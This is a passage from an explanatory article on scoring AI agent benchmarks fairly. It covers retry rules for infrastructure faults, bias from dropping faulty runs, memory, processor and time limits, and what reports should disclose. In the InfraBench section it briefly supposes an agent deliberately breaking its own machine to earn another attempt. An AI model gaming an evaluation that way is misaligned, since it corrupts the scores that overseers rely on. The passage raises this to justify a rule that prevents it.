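A score can be correct even when many of the runs are invalid. If f is 10% and g is 15%, a quarter of the runs are invalid, but an agent with p = 60% still scores 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.15 = 60% because the errors happen to cancel. An agent with p = 20% would score 30% on the same machines.

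An evaluator who knows f and g could in principle solve the formula for p using the score. But anyone who has identified the faulty runs well enough to know f and g can usually just repeat those runs. The formula also assumes that faults are equally likely whether or not the agent was going to succeed, which is often untrue.

### Which runs to repeat and which to count

Most benchmarks repeat a run if the model's provider stops responding, and count the failure if the agent edits the wrong record. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of computer-use agents, applies the simplest form of this rule. Its harness retries infrastructure failures, but ends and scores the run when the agent fails. The decision is harder when the agent could see an infrastructure fault, may have caused it, or had already finished its work.

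*LegacyWorld* reran or excluded runs with provider or infrastructure faults before calculating totals, and counted runs as failures if they ended unsuccessfully for a reason visible to the model. The agents had a built-in way to stop safely if the screen was not as expected, and such a stop would normally count as a failure. That is fair if the agent misread the screen. But if the patient-record program had failed to open, stopping would be the right decision, and the run would qualify both as an infrastructure fault to rerun or exclude and as a failure to count. GPT-5.4 ended 27 of its 28 runs without success and without damaging any records. The paper describes this as conservative behaviour, but readers cannot tell from the totals alone whether some of those screens were faulty.

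In their coding tests, Li and colleagues count a zero as a failed attempt only if the verifier ran the tests and returned a result. If a network, container or model-service fault interrupts a run, they restart it from a fresh copy of the same start state. If the fault occurs during verification, they rerun the verifier on the saved final state where they can. Running out of time or steps still counts as a failure. Rerunning the verifier would suit the Moodle enrolment task well. If the verifier cannot connect to the database, the evaluator can restart the database and query it again, and the agent keeps the result of its work.

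*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on repairing and configuring servers and networks, counts every attempt once the agent is allowed to act. If a fault occurs before then, the harness retries without recording a score. After that point, the attempt counts even if the agent damages its own machine, for example by disabling a network interface. Otherwise an agent could get another attempt by breaking the machine. If the damage prevents the verifier from running, the attempt scores zero.

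This rule is easy to apply, but it seems to make no exception for outside faults in the middle of a run. That is defensible when the task is to reconfigure a network, because it may be hard to tell whether the agent broke it. But an agent booking a hotel can rarely bring down the website, so counting every outage against it would mostly measure bad luck. Some faults also provide no evidence about the agent's work. RecreationWorld, for example, discards a run after a failed isolation check without lowering the model's score.

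Retrying a genuine failure gives the agent a second chance. An agent with a 60% success rate that received one retry after every failure would score

1 − 0.4² = 84%

A harness can accidentally raise an agent's score by retrying genuine failures. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of runs. If the harness misclassifies one genuine failure in ten as an infrastructure fault and retries it once, the expected score rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 62.4%. The runner of the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering, retries only the faults it classifies as infrastructure faults. It records the number of attempts and the reason for each earlier failure, and reports results with and without retries. A large difference between the two results would be a reason to inspect the retried runs.

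### Why the rule has to come before the results

Suppose an agent completes 100 runs. Ninety are clean, and the agent passes 54 of them. In the other ten the environment was faulty, and the agent passes four. The same runs then support several scores:

| What the evaluator does with the ten faulty runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores all ten as failures | 54 / 100 | 54.0% |
| Counts them as recorded | 58 / 100 | 58.0% |
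| Drops all ten | 54 / 90 | 60.0% |
| Drops only the six failures | 58 / 94 | 61.7% |

Dropping only the failures is the worst of these methods. It removes six failures for being unreliable but keeps four passes from equally unreliable runs. Evaluators can do this without meaning to favor the agent, because people investigate failures and rarely question a pass. If the evaluator then counts a rival agent's faulty runs as recorded, two identical agents will score 3.7 points apart.

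If evaluators choose the rule after seeing the scores, they can pick any row of the table and justify it. Fixing the rule in advance, as Kadu and colleagues did for EnvOS, prevents this. The rule should also define a faulty run by evidence from the environment, such as a failed pre-run check or a connection error in the log, and it should apply regardless of the run's verdict.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) shows how such rules tend to arise. In the first run, the researchers counted 30 episodes as failures although a connection error to the model had ended them. They then adopted the rule that infrastructure failures are repeated and never counted. Later, the service that gave the agent its vision went offline. The agent correctly reported this but received a failing grade. Since then, the researchers have treated every episode with such an error as inconclusive,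 even if the agent passed, so that they don't keep lucky passes. They also list each incident that invalidated episodes, so readers can see that the rules came after the faults.

Excluding only the runs in which a fault changed the grade can also be a mistake. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tests personal assistants with a simulated user, a language model that answers their questions. The simulated user sometimes gave a wrong answer, and the researchers excluded the 32 runs in which this changed the grade.

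Excluding only the runs in which a fault changed the verdict can bias the pass rate. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 60% and a fault forces 10 of 100 runs to fail. The fault changes the verdict only in the six runs that the agent would have passed. Excluding those six leaves 54 passes in 94 runs, or 57.4%, because the four runs that would have failed anyway still count against the agent. In the assistants study, wrong answers changed a grade only 2% of the time, so any distortion is probably small, and its direction depends on which grades changed.

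Dropping every faulty run is safe only if faults are equally common on easy and hard tasks. Hard tasks may have more faults, since long tasks give a service more time to crash. For example, an agent might succeed 80% of the time on 50 easy tasks and 40% of the time on 50 hard ones, for a true average of 60%. If 20 of the hard runs are faulty, dropping them leaves 40 easy passes and 12 hard ones in 80 runs, or 65%. Repeating the faulty runs avoids this error. If that is impossible, the evaluator can calculate the success rate for each group of tasks and then average those rates.

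If a run still can't be scored after a repeat, *AGIBenchmark* reports two scores, one that counts such runs as failures and one that counts them as passes. In the example above, this would give a range from 54% to 64%. The benchmark did not need the range, because all 1,080 of its runs received a score.

Researchers in other fields use the term preregistration for settling their methods before they collect data. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI-testing bodies, describes it as best practice for AI evaluations. The guide mainly covers simpler tests of models, but the network says its practices apply to many agent tests too. No list of rules will cover every fault. When a new fault appears, the evaluator can write a rule for it, apply the rule to every agent's runs and publish the scores from before and after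 the change.

### Memory, processors and time

Scores can also shift when nothing is broken. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of the same Claude model under six resource settings, with the same harness and the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processor capacity each task should have. At the strictest setting, a container received exactly that amount, and the system killed it as soon as it used more. The most generous setting had no limit.

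| Resources allowed | Runs with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly stopped containers from crashing during brief peaks in usage. The score barely changed because most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. This is an exception to the simple formula, in which every fault lowers the expected number of successes by the agent's average success rate.

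Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost four points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the agent was now solving tasks that it could not have solved with less memory. One task requires fitting a statistical model, and some AI models begin by installing several large data-analysis packages. If memory is limited, the container crashes during the installation, although another agent could pass by writing the mathematics in a short program.

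A run that exhausts its memory may therefore be either invalid or a fair failure, and a reference solution helps to decide which. Buchanan and colleagues require the known-correct solution and the verifier to run reliably, and for tasks with resource faults they raised the limit to at least about 1.5 times what the solution and verifier had needed. If the reference solution fits comfortably and an agent still runs out, the agent has probably chosen a memory-intensive method, and the failure can stand. If the reference solution does not fit, the environment is at fault. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system kills the container, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain.

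Processor settings can also cause an agent's program to start too many threads. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents speed up scientific software, one program detected all 192 of the host computer's processors and started one thread for each. It ran for 11 minutes, compared with 1.5 seconds when it used four threads. A strong agent might notice the problem, but a harness with a short time limit would record a failure for many other agents.

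In a related fault, parallel builds in one Terminal-Bench task ran out of memory. The company Z.ai fixed this by limiting the number of processors the task could see. Z.ai reports that this and other environment fixes raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9% without any change to the instructions.

Time limits may matter even more. In the tests by Buchanan and colleagues, over half of the failed runs ran out of time. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one harness than with another. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, so the lower score had mainly come from the slower harness running out of time.

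These studies measured only command-line work, and the effect varies between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. In desktop tasks, an office program on a machine with too little memory might only open slowly, which would delay the agent and perhaps never appear as an error. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads below three points until the configurations are documented and match, which seems reasonable for desktop benchmarks too.

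### What a report should disclose

The most useful disclosure is a count of all planned runs by outcome. The figures below are invented and describe the two equally capable agents from earlier, one tested with 10% of runs forced to fail and the other with 30%.

| Entry in the report | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs planned | 100 | 100 |
| Runs with a faulty environment | 10 | 30 |
| Passes in the clean runs | 54 of 90 | 42 of 70 |
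| Score with every run counted | 54% | 42% |
| Score from clean runs only | 60% | 60% |
| Lowest and highest possible score | 54–64% | 42–72% |

On its own, the fourth row makes A look much better than B. The fifth row doesn't show that B's result is based on fewer runs. The last row shows that many results are still possible for B unless someone repeats its 30 faulty runs.

In their analysis of why agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues reported excluding about 27% of the original runs because of infrastructure errors. If an agent scored 60% on the remaining 73%, its score across all the runs could have been anywhere from about 44%, if it had failed every excluded run, to about 71%, if it had passed them all.

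The report should break down the faulty runs by cause and by agent, and include the number of repeats. The breakdown by agent matters because thirty faults that all hit one agent can change the ranking, while thirty spread evenly over all agents mostly lower the scores together. The report should also include the rule for invalid runs, the date the evaluator set it, and any later changes. If the harness makes pre-run checks, the report should include how often they failed and what happened next.

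Other evaluators also need to know the test conditions, including the versions of the operating system, applications, tasks and verifiers, the type of machine, the guaranteed and maximum memory, the time limit, the network policy and the dates of the runs. CAISI, the AI-testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, had been running the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state a preferred setting, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading the run records that the others had published.

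Full run records make such discoveries possible. They should include screenshots, because in the audit of 150 failures GPT-5.5 detected 14 verifier errors with screenshots and only eight without them. An evaluator who cannot publish everything, perhaps because the tasks must stay secret, can release a representative sample. The sample should include passes, because errors in runs scored as passes, such as the stale "135" in a flight report, don't appear among the failures.
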